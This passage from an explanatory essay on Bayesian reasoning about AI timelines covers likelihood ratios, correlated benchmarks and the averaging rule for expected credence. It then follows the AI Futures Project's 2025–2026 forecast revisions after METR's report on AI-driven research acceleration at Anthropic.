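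A likelihood ratio also depends on what a person already knows. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the AI systems that won medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad solved five problems that were no harder than ones AI could already do, and failed on a sixth that was much harder than anything AI had solved. Google had announced in May that its Deep Think system could solve a medium-hard problem from the equivalent American contest. Anyone who had followed such results learned something from the medals about how reliable the systems were, but little about new abilities.

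Christiano's 15-point increase was meant for someone learning of the gold medal all at once in 2022. By the summer of 2025, much of that evidence had already arrived. Suppose that just before the contest he gave a gold medal an 80% chance, and still expected his credence to be 40% after a win and 23.7% otherwise. His credence would already have been 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 23.7%, or 36.7%, so the medal should have added about three points. Adding all 15 would have counted the earlier evidence twice.

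### Results that share a cause

People make the same mistake when they multiply the likelihood ratios of results that tend to occur together. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within ten years, or odds of 1 to 4. A new model then sets a record on a coding benchmark, and the forecaster thinks this was 60% likely if AGI is that close and 20% likely if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the credence rises to 43%. A week later the same model sets a record on a science benchmark. Taken alone, this result would also have a likelihood ratio of 3, and multiplying by 3 again gives odds of 9 to 4, or 69%.

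But a model that is good at coding is usually good at science too. For the second result, the forecaster needs its probability given the first:

P(E₂ | E₁ and H) / P(E₂ | E₁ and not H)

Given the coding record, the science record might be 90% likely if AGI is close and 80% likely if it isn't. Its likelihood ratio is then only 1.125, and the credence ends at 46% instead of 69%.

Benchmark scores rise and fall together. In *One Capability or Many*, Zhu (2026) examined 96 model configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks of a leaderboard of leading models. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and a single component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) puts that share at 90% for 19 models on five older benchmarks. Some pairs of benchmarks may be much less correlated. The latter paper found a correlation of only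 0.04 between a coding test and a test of hard general knowledge, though it included pairs with as few as five models in common.

These correlations are not likelihood ratios. They partly reflect newer models doing better at everything, and release date explained about half the variation in Zhu's main factor. Additional benchmarks also provide some information of their own. When Zhu predicted scores on one benchmark from the other eleven, three factors did slightly better than one with linear methods, but not with methods based on decision trees. A forecaster still has to judge how surprising the second result would be to someone who knew the first, and a correlation near 0.8 suggests it would not be very surprising.

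The error from treating related results as independent grows quickly with the number of results. If twelve results are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, their combined ratio is about 130, which raises a credence of 20% to 97%. If the first has a ratio of 1.5 but each of the other eleven has a ratio of only 1.05 given the results before it, the credence rises to 39%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of discussion between people who thought an AI catastrophe by 2100 was unlikely (final median 0.12%) and people who were concerned about one (final median 20%). They looked for questions, mostly resolving by 2030, whose answers would change their minds. The researchers expected one of the best questions to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. They did not know how strongly the answers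 to different questions were correlated, so they could not estimate the effect of several together, and twenty such questions might not close all of the gap.

### A year without the event

Davidson's formula lowered the annual chance of AGI after every year without it, and any other timeline needs an adjustment too. A year without transformative AI rules out one part of the timeline, and the rest has to grow in proportion so that the total is still 100%. Take an invented timeline that gives 10% to arrival in 2027:

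| Arrival | Credence at the start of 2027 | Credence a year later, if it has not arrived |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 0% |
| 2028–2031 | 30% | 33% |
| 2032–2036 | 20% | 22% |
| Later or never | 40% | 44% |

Each remaining share is the old one divided by 0.9. The chance of arrival by the end of 2036 falls from 60% to 56%. If the forecaster spreads the 2032–2036 share evenly over those years, the median moves from the middle of 2034 to the autumn of 2035. This shift follows from the original forecast, although a median that moves about a year later each year can look like an excuse.

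But the forecaster must also account for what else happened during the year. If the AI progress seen in 2027 was 1.5 times as likely under arrival by 2036 as under later arrival, the 56% rises to 65%, which is above the forecaster's original probability.

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Scott Alexander says he thinks people make a mistake when they dismiss concern about the next generation of AI models because the last few turned out to be safe. He imagines a doctor who tells a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may be unsafe, and then says the same about 250 mg and 500 mg. The patient survives each dose, concludes that the doctor is a fraud, and dies after taking 1,000 mg.

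A short safe record is only weak evidence against a modest warning, because it barely distinguishes one low level of risk from another. An observer who starts with even odds between a 2% risk at each step and no risk at all should still give the 2% theory a probability of 48.5% after three safe steps. If that theory had instead put the risk at 90% per step, three safe steps would cut its odds by a factor of a thousand.

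Alexander limits the argument to dangers that grow over time or with dose. The argument also works only if the forecaster stated the probability at the time, since anyone who warned vaguely can say after a safe year that they only meant 2%.

### Today's credence as an average of later ones

Evidence can surprise people, but their own reactions to it should not surprise them on average. Suppose that a piece of evidence E will either appear or not. A claim H can be true in two ways, with E or without it, so:

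P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E)

The second line follows from the definition of conditional probability. Its right-hand side is the average of the two credences the person might hold after looking, weighted by how likely each is, so today's credence must equal that average. The same reasoning works for any number of possible findings and stages. Christiano's figures satisfy this equality, since 8% × 40% + 92% × 23.7% = 25%.

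This rule, which some people call conservation of expected evidence, allows a person to predict the direction of a change but not to expect a rise on average. Someone with a 1% credence may think there is a 90% chance of moving to 1.1% and a 10% chance of falling to 0.1%. The average is 0.99% + 0.01%, or 1%, because the small chance of a larger fall balances the likely small rise. But a person who is sure of being at 5% next year has no reason to say 1% today.

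The rule also limits how likely a large rise can be. Let c be today's credence, and let q be the chance that it will later be at least k times as high. Credences can't be negative, so the average of the later credences is at least q × kc. That average must equal c, which gives:

q × kc ≤ c, and therefore q ≤ 1/k

This extends to the chance of *ever* reaching kc. If a person stops updating the first time their credence reaches kc, their final credences still average c, because the rule holds at every step before the stop. So the chance of ever reaching k times today's credence is at most 1/k. A person at 1% can give at most a 50% chance to ever reaching 2%, 10% to reaching 10%, and 2% to reaching 50%. The chance equals the limit only if the credence falls to zero whenever it fails to reach the higher figure.

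The same limit applies to doubt. Someone who is 99.99% sure of disaster has 0.01% doubt, and can assign at most a 1% chance to their confidence ever falling to 99%.

An ideal reasoner's beliefs are also unlikely to swing back and forth repeatedly. A belief at 20% has at most a two-thirds chance of ever reaching 30%. From there, it has at most a seven-eighths chance of returning to 20%, because the probability that the claim is false has to rise from 70% to 80%. The chance of making this round trip ten times is therefore below half a percent, so people who expect their worry about AI to rise and fall every few weeks are not reasoning ideally.

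### Expecting to be more worried later

In a 2023 essay on predictable updating about AI risk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied these limits to the fear that AI systems with the wrong goals will cause an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith had noticed that whenever a company released a better model, many people who had not been worried became worried. That is reasonable if the model surprised them. People who expected rapid progress should have taken most of that progress into account before the release.

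Someone who gives catastrophe a 1% chance should be at least 90% confident of never being at 10%. This is demanding because it covers every demonstration, accident and expert warning of the coming decades. Carlsmith imagines a skeptic who will stay below 0.1% until the argument for AI risk appears in a leading scientific journal. If publication has a 10% chance of happening and would take the skeptic above 1%, the skeptic should already be above 0.1%. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Someone with that credence should see no more than a one in 50,000 chance of ever reaching 1%. Thorstad later called even his original estimate too generous, and doubted that estimating the risk made sense.

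Carlsmith suggests that people break these limits because they may accept a prediction in the abstract without feeling its force. His main example concerns GPT-6, then a distant prospect. Suppose someone thinks the model is 80% likely to be frighteningly capable. They will put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so their credence today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But because the model is hard to picture, they guess that seeing a frighteningly capable one would put them at only 20%, which makes their credence today 18%. When the model arrives and is that capable, they jump to 50%. Most of this jump comes from a change of mind about what a capable model implies, since they already thought the model was likely to be capable.

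Someone who reacts to evidence more strongly than they expected to can lose money predictably. Take a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. Today they would agree to sell it for $30 if an AI model proves frightening, because they expect to value it at $20 by then. If the model does prove frightening, they value the ticket at $50 but must sell it for $30.

Carlsmith caught himself doing something similar after reading about an experiment in which 25 AI characters lived together in a small simulated town. He felt more inclined to believe that our own world is a simulation, yet a year earlier he would have thought it very likely that somebody would run such an experiment. He also reconsidered his 2021 estimate of a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. He had put the chance of developing the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%, so his estimate implied a risk of only about 8% if it was developed.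 He realized that he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would suggest when facing such systems, and he soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

This reasoning works only if the later, more frightened self is the better judge. A person with a phobia of flying knows that a crash will seem much more likely after takeoff, but shouldn't raise their estimate while still on the ground. Carlsmith trusts his future self on AI because that self will have seen more, and says he would defer just as much if that self were calmer. Probability theory shows that the two estimates conflict, but not which self to trust. A person who expects their estimate to rise a lot on average should therefore either raise it now or regard the later fear as a mistake.

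A person can coherently think that their estimate of a risk will probably rise. Carlsmith credits the researcher Katja Grace with the example of a boat on a river. A passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall there is big enough to kill, so the estimated risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. The passenger has an 80% chance of seeing no sign, which would raise the estimate to 10%, and a 20% chance of seeing the sign, which would lower it to zero. The passenger will probably become more worried, even though survival remains likely throughout.

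A skeptic about AI risk can be in the same position. If AGI is likely but not certain, and would bring a small risk that nobody can rule out in advance, worry should grow as AGI gets closer and fall once the danger has passed. But this growth has a limit. The passenger who sees no sign should go from 8% to 10%, and one who goes to 50% must have learned something else or started with the wrong number. The example also assumes that the passenger can't hear from a distance how big the waterfall is. When clues about the danger arrive early, people should usually expect to move towards what they already think is true. A skeptic who expects to become steadily more worried should find out why.

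Carlsmith thinks someone who said 0.00002% and now finds 20% more reasonable should say 20% and admit that the first number was wrong, rather than keep the old estimate for the sake of consistency. Very small probabilities are hard to state precisely, so a person who revises one after a minute's thought has not necessarily broken a rule about evidence. Grace suggests that swings in mood may happen because people can keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, so different considerations dominate on different days, rather than because they reason badly.

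Kevin Dorst, a philosopher at MIT, disputes the averaging rule itself. He argues that people can sometimes rationally predict which way their beliefs will move, and applies the idea to political polarization. *Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization* defends the rule. Dorst's argument concerns ambiguous evidence, where people can't be sure how they should respond, and much of the evidence about AI is ambiguous. If he is right, a predictable rise in worry is not proof of a mistake, though it still needs an explanation.

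### Comparing movement with uncertainty

The averaging rule concerns expectations, which nobody else can see. The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derived from it a test that uses only the credences a person reports over time. They measure how much the credence moved and how much uncertainty the person lost:

Movement = Σ (pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²

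Uncertainty = p(1 − p)

A credence p has uncertainty p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and is zero at 0% and 100%. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in credence. For someone who updates correctly, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. If p is today's credence and q is the next one, q must average p, so the average of (q − p)² equals the average of q² minus p². The fall in uncertainty, p(1 − p) − q(1 − q), has the same average. Adding up the steps extends the result to any period.

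When a question resolves, no uncertainty remains, so total movement should on average equal the starting value of p(1 − p). For a credence of 10%, this is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the answer arrives all at once, there is a 10% chance of a movement of 0.9² = 0.81 and a 90% chance of a movement of 0.1² = 0.01, for an average of 0.09. The average is the same if the credence first goes to either 50% or zero before the answer arrives. The test is attractive for questions about AI because this average doesn't depend on whether the news arrives at once or in stages, and an observer needn't know what the right credence was at any point. An observer can also apply the test before a question resolves, by comparing the movement so far with the uncertainty lost.

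Augenblick and Rabin applied this test to forecasts from Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, in which 3,408 people made 593,218 probability estimates about 291 geopolitical events. Movement exceeded the fall in uncertainty by 20%, so as a group the forecasters changed their minds too much for what they learned. Careless reporting is an unlikely explanation, because random errors would need a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points around a credence of 50% to produce that much excess movement. The tendency also persisted within individuals. Among people who made an above-average number of estimates, excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

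Other sources of probabilities did better. A website's algorithm for predicting baseball games moved about 7% too little. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much, and about 1% too much once the researchers removed very small trades.

Excess movement may occur because people read too much into new information or because they forget what they knew before. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial markets that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. If the pattern holds for AI, people who follow it closely will tend to make too much of the weekly news, and everyone may make too little of a real breakthrough. However, neither study included forecasts about AI, and the geopolitical questions resolved within a few years.

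It would be wrong to conclude from one person's record on one question that they overreact or underreact. The equality holds only on average, and a single history can be far from it. A 10% credence that resolves in one step shows a movement of either 0.01 or 0.81, although the average is 0.09. To reject correct updating at the usual 5% level from one history that starts at 10%, Augenblick and Rabin's bound requires a total movement above 1.64, which is more than 160 swings of ten percentage points each. The bound is cautious because it allows for every possible pattern of evidence, but even their more practical test is weak on small samples. In simulations of people who moderately overreacted, it detected the overreaction only 10% of the time with ten histories, compared with about 5% expected by chance, and 62% of the time with a hundred.

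Too little movement in a single history proves even less. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to a sudden AI catastrophe by 2050, and lowers it by half a percentage point after each of twenty intervals without one, until it reaches zero. These small steps are the right response to a danger that could strike without warning, even though the total movement (the sum of the squared changes) is only 0.0005, against an expected 0.09. This is also the most likely history if the original 10% was correct. The expected movement is much larger because in roughly one case in ten the catastrophe happens and the credence jumps to 100%.

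The test can find incoherence across many questions, but passing it does not show that someone's beliefs about AI are right. A person who starts from a badly mistaken prior and updates it correctly will usually pass, and so will a person who never notices some of the evidence.

The test also needs probabilities for a stated event, while many AI forecasters publish only a single year. Augenblick and Rabin prove that an observer who doesn't know how wide the underlying distribution was cannot call any sequence of changes in its average too erratic to be rational. An expected date that jumps from 2060 to 2035 and back might reflect enormous uncertainty instead of bad reasoning. If forecasters also state the variance of their distributions, the equality holds in another form, in which the expected squared movement in the average date equals the expected fall in variance. Judging how a group such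 as the AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts of AI progress therefore requires its full distributions as well as its headline dates.

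## Revising a timeline model after it is surprised

The AI Futures Project is a small forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland. It publishes its forecast dates, the distributions around them and its reasons for changing them. The group moved its dates later at the end of 2025 and then earlier three times in 2026. The last change, on 10 November, followed evidence of a speed-up that had a probability of less than 4% under even the most aggressive version of its model.

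### AI 2027 and its critics

The group became known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario it published in April 2025. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Its authors' median forecasts were later than the title suggests. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 when the scenario came out. Lifland's median for a "superhuman coder" was 2030, although the group's own model gave December 2028.

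One version of that model extended a trend in time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Suppose an AI has a horizon of two hours, and automating software engineering would require a horizon of 2,000 hours, or about a working year. The horizon would have to grow a thousandfold, or about ten doublings, which would take about 40 months if each doubling took four months.

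The modelers also considered a faster path on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes d months:

Time for n doublings = d(1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

Ten doublings then take 26 months instead of 40. As n grows, the total approaches 10d, so after 40 months the horizon becomes infinite.

The blogger titotal criticized this and other assumptions in June 2025. If progress accelerates this way, the forecast depends surprisingly little on what AI can do today. If the AI in the example could manage only two-minute tasks, it would need about six more doublings. These would add two years to the forecast at a constant pace, but less than seven months on the accelerating path.

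In its reply, the group agreed that a graph it had shared on social media did not closely represent the model's typical path. It dropped one argument for accelerating growth, about the gap between public and internal AI systems. It also accepted that its forecast for RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, didn't fit its own time-horizon trend. It paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes. A year later, the group wrote that people still disagreed strongly about the accelerating path, and that this disagreement could lead to vastly different dates.

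### The AI Futures Model

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) replaced the old model at the end of December 2025 and put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had. A large part of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated.

The model follows a quantity called effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. Each simulated history works roughly like this:

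1. The computer draws a value for every uncertain parameter, such as how fast time horizons are doubling or what horizon would be enough to automate coding.
2. Effective compute determines how much coding AI can do and how good its "research taste" is, meaning its skill at choosing experiments and learning from them.
3. AI and human labor, together with the computing power available for experiments, determine how fast researchers improve the software.
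4. Better software and more computing power raise effective compute, and the cycle repeats.

The computer records when each simulated history reaches a milestone, and thousands of histories give a distribution of dates. The forecasters then adjust this distribution by hand for what they think the model leaves out.

The group uses three main milestones. A leading company with an Automated Coder would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. With a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), the company would rather rely on automated researchers alone for all its research than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

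Medians for the Automated Coder moved as follows:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

### The revisions of April and August 2026

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) attributed the April change mainly to faster progress in coding. Newly tested models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

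That last change was a judgment about how to interpret the measurements. Lowering the requirement brought the date forward by about six months, because tripling a horizon takes about 1.6 doublings at four months each.

METR (2026) had also enlarged its set of test tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a human eight hours or longer, to 31. It had timed humans on only 5 of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest, and it warned that the trend was somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

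By August the group had found time horizons unsatisfactory, since nobody knew what horizon would amount to an Automated Coder. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other methods. One extrapolated the revenue of AI companies. The other, which they preferred, used coding "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. If U is today's uplift, and the excess over 1 doubles every d months, the time until uplift reaches a target U* is:

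Months remaining = d × log₂[(U* − 1) / (U − 1)]

Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a target of 20. These estimates give a wait of 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, which puts the date at May 2028. His overall median was earlier, partly because the full model allows progress to accelerate.

These inputs were hard to measure. In April, Anthropic's employees reported an average uplift of 4, with a doubling time of about 3.5 months after an adjustment. Those figures would cut the wait from 21 months to 9. But METR (2026) had criticized how Anthropic interpreted a survey of its staff, citing the sample size, the framing of the questions and earlier evidence that people judge such speed-ups badly. When METR (2026) timed open-source developers, AI cut task times by about 18% for one group and 4% for another, which are uplifts of only about 1.2 and 1.04. Both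 results were consistent with no effect. METR thought these estimates were too low, because developers who expected AI to help them a lot were less willing to take part.

All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made the group somewhat more confident. But the same few people had chosen the inputs for every method, and they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously leaned towards confirming their existing views.

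### METR's report and the November update

Less than three months later, the group had to explain a much larger speed-up than it had expected. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks investigating how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, hiring and AI use. Their main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025, the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

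METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If r is the new pace divided by the old one, and s is AI's share of the increase, the speed-up due to AI is:

AI-attributable speed-up = 1 + s(r − 1)

With r = 1.9 and s = 0.8, this is 1.72. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used a figure of 1.7, which it placed five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had found measurable progress running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, with uplift among the measures furthest behind. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the 65% figure to about 75%.

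A 1.7-fold speed-up in overall progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, considers a doubling of progress. If computing power and better software each provide half of normal progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Software research also needs computing power for experiments. In a simple model where labor and experiments matter equally, software research speeds up with the square root of labor, so tripling its pace takes nine times as much labor. Allowing for other assumptions, Cotra puts the range at four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because each further improvement is harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve.

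The group now forecast that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, its most aggressive forecaster, had given even odds that one would arrive before 2029. The group also gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. These forecasts assume nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially.

### Filtering simulated histories

To update the model, Lifland and colleagues kept its existing parameters and discarded the simulated histories that did not match METR's estimate. This applies Bayes' rule, because parameter values that rarely produce the observed speed-up almost disappear from the remaining histories, leaving mostly values that often produce it.

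A made-up example has 10,000 histories of two kinds. In steady histories, the speed-up from AI builds gradually, while in surging ones it stays small until mid-2026 and then rises steeply.

| | Steady | Surging | Share surging |
|---|---|---|---|
| All histories | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Speed-up near 1.7 in November | 150 | 250 | 63% |
| Also near 1.2 in May | 100 | 50 | 33% |

The November speed-up appears in 25% of surging histories and 1.7% of steady ones, a likelihood ratio of about 15. This raises the odds of a surging history from 1 to 9 to 5 to 3. If surging histories reach a SAR in early 2027 and steady ones in late 2027, the first filter moves the median to early 2027.

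The second filter makes the forecast date later. A speed-up of 1.2 in May means the rise to 1.7 was less steep than in most of the histories that pass the first filter, so further growth should be slower too. Lifland and colleagues found the same pattern. When they filtered only on 1.7 in November, the median date for a SAR was February 2027, and adding an estimate of 1.2 for May made the dates later.

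The group compared the filtered model with simpler calculations:

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, assuming exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
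| Use a toy model by Tom Davidson, if software improvements alone can sustain an explosion | Some time in 2027 |

These checks show that the date does not depend on the most complicated parts of the model. But several of them rely on data or self-reports from Anthropic, so the dates they give will all be too early if the company's recent progress was a temporary burst or its staff overestimate how much AI helps them.

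### When to re-weight the model and when to replace it

An outcome that a model gave a 4% chance doesn't refute the model, because a well-calibrated forecaster who tracks 25 separate quantities should expect about one such surprise. But the speed-up of research drives this model's later dates, and the other authors' versions gave a speed-up of 1.7 an even lower probability than Kokotajlo's did.

Bayes' rule can compare whole models as well as parameters. Suppose a forecaster was 80% confident in the model's structure. They gave the observation a 4% chance if that structure was right and a 20% chance if the model left out something important. After the observation, the odds in favor of the model fall from 4:1 to 0.8:1, so confidence in it drops to 44%. Filtering alone misses this change because it only finds the best explanation within the existing model.

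Filtering is enough when the surviving histories also fit evidence that wasn't used to select them. In the typical surviving history, AI's research taste already matched that of a median human researcher in September 2026. This is more believable because preliminary tests had shown Claude Opus 5 performing as well as expert humans on research tasks whose results can be checked.

The estimates of uplift fit less well. Under Kokotajlo's August figures, coding uplift should have reached about 2.5 by mid-November. Cotra's reasoning implies that research labor as a whole was about ten times faster, and coding should have sped up even more. Either coding uplift was already far above 2 in August, or METR's estimate is too high, or the model is wrong about how labor turns into progress. These explanations have different consequences for 2027, and we cannot tell which is right by filtering on overall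 speed.

Lifland and colleagues considered changes to the model's parameters and structure but said they could not reach strong conclusions. Until they do, February 2027 is best read as what the old model implies if METR's figure is right. They themselves forecast only that a SAR would probably arrive sometime in 2027.

The model's history is another reason not to rely on re-weighting alone. The December 2025 version had later dates largely because its authors expected less speed-up from AI before coding was fully automated. Eleven months later, that early speed-up was where the model differed most from METR's estimate. If the December version had used a wider distribution for it, both the shift to later dates and the shift back would have been smaller.

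### How much rests on one report

The group said METR's report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), was the biggest single source of its November revision. Outsiders can check only part of the report, which states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could help its competitors. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the full report, notes that the redactions include METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI.

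METR itself would not have been surprised by an overall pace anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old one. The formula for the AI-attributable speed-up shows how much the choice matters:

| Assumption | Overall pace | AI's share | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's main estimates | 1.9 | 80% | 1.72 |
| A smaller share for AI | 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 80% | 1.32 |
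| METR's lowest alternative analysis | 1.1 | 80% | 1.08 |
| METR's highest alternative analysis | 2.9 | 80% | 2.52 |

The third row would have surprised forecasters much less than the first. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR suggested two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

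The shape of the curve is uncertain too. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a user of the LessWrong forum redrew METR's graph and found that a jump with the Mythos family of models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, fitted the data quite well. METR argued against a jump with no acceleration after it, but dprkay's version includes both a jump and acceleration. If the jump came partly from training a larger model, it would be weaker evidence of how fast progress will be next year.

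Setting a filter at 1.7 treats an uncertain measurement as a fact. Suppose a forecaster trusts the model enough to start with a 4% credence that the true speed-up is at least 1.7, and thinks a report like METR's is ten times as likely if that is true as if it isn't. The report raises the odds from 1:24 to 10:24, which is a credence of only 29%. Reaching 80% would take a likelihood ratio of 96 instead of 10. Anyone who accepts 1.7 because of this report therefore either trusts METR far more than the model or already had other reasons to doubt the model.

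Mowshowitz points out that six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. In August Anthropic had said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version stated this with less certainty, and that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold for automated research. These findings make a simple error in METR's calculation less likely, but they all concern one company and rely heavily on its data.

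Evidence from elsewhere is mixed. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, but attributed it to the arrival of reasoning models, a different cause from AI automating research. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared extrapolated time horizons with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted.

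Naam's figures and METR's can both be right, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and Naam looked at the messier work that people do inside companies. Greenblatt found a similar split in the essay for Redwood Research. On programming tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check, AI's time horizon was around 20 times as long as on METR's tests, while on random tasks inside AI companies it was a half to a third as long. A SAR would have to do the messy work as well, so a speed-up on well-specified tasks is weaker evidence about its date than it first appears. METR's report still justifies moving the forecast substantially earlier, but with less confidence than if 1.7 were known.

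### Revisions in both directions

Progress that is faster than the historical trend can still be a reason to expect transformative AI later, if even faster progress had seemed plausible. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen plausible arguments for very fast progress in 2025. On that path, AI might have reached a time horizon of eight hours, at 50% reliability, by August. Horizons doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 210 days historically. But Greenblatt judged that progress was not much faster than the historical rate and saw no very large jumps.

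An invented example shows how this works. Before the year begins, a forecaster considers three paths:

| Path | Credence before | Chance of AGI by 2029 on this path | Chance of the observed progress | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical trend | 50% | 10% | 20% | 36% |
| Somewhat faster | 25% | 20% | 60% | 55% |
| Much faster | 25% | 60% | 10% | 9% |

The chance of AGI by 2029 falls from 25% to 20%, although the evidence favors progress faster than the trend. Lifland made a similar point in 2025 about a four-month doubling time. Kokotajlo, who had given AGI by 2027 a 50% chance, should lower his estimate a little, while Lifland, who had given it 20–25%, should keep his about the same.

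In 2026, Greenblatt revised his forecast the other way, towards faster progress. In both years, he compared what had happened with his stated expectations and moved his forecast in the direction of the difference, rather than simply following the news.

The AI Futures Project also gave reasons for each change, some better than others. New test results and METR's investigation were evidence about the world. The December 2025 change came largely from the group reconsidering how much AI would speed up research, and part of the April change came from Kokotajlo reconsidering what an Automated Coder would need. This rethinking can correct a mistake, but it can also add noise. A long run of such changes would suggest that the earlier distributions were too narrow.

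The size of the movements doesn't show whether the forecasters revised their beliefs correctly. In August, Lifland's 80% interval for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, and the median of a distribution that wide can move by several years without any error in updating. Kokotajlo's interval was much narrower, from January 2027 to April 2030. Augenblick and Rabin compare how much beliefs move with how much uncertainty falls, but that comparison requires many more forecasts than this group has made.

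Others can judge the November revision by working out how strong the evidence would have to be to justify it. Lifland's published percentiles put the chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2027 between 10% and 50%, and a SAR is harder to build. If his credence in a SAR by then was 15%, moving to 55% takes a likelihood ratio of about 7. That is high for one report with most of its best evidence missing, but it isn't absurd when a model has just failed to predict the quantity its forecast depends on most.

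The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the revision but put the probability of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought many of them should have revised their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress. His criticism is fair to those who had ignored the companies' statements, but less fair to those who had discounted them because the companies were describing their own success, since METR's staff could examine data that outsiders could not.

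Forecasts of a SAR in 2027 will resolve much sooner than most forecasts about transformative AI. If 2027 ends without one and development has continued at full speed, Lifland and colleagues will lose credibility relative to forecasters who gave lower probabilities. But if companies or governments slow development substantially, as the group urges, the forecast's condition won't be met and nobody will be able to score it.

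## Allowing for errors in the argument or the model

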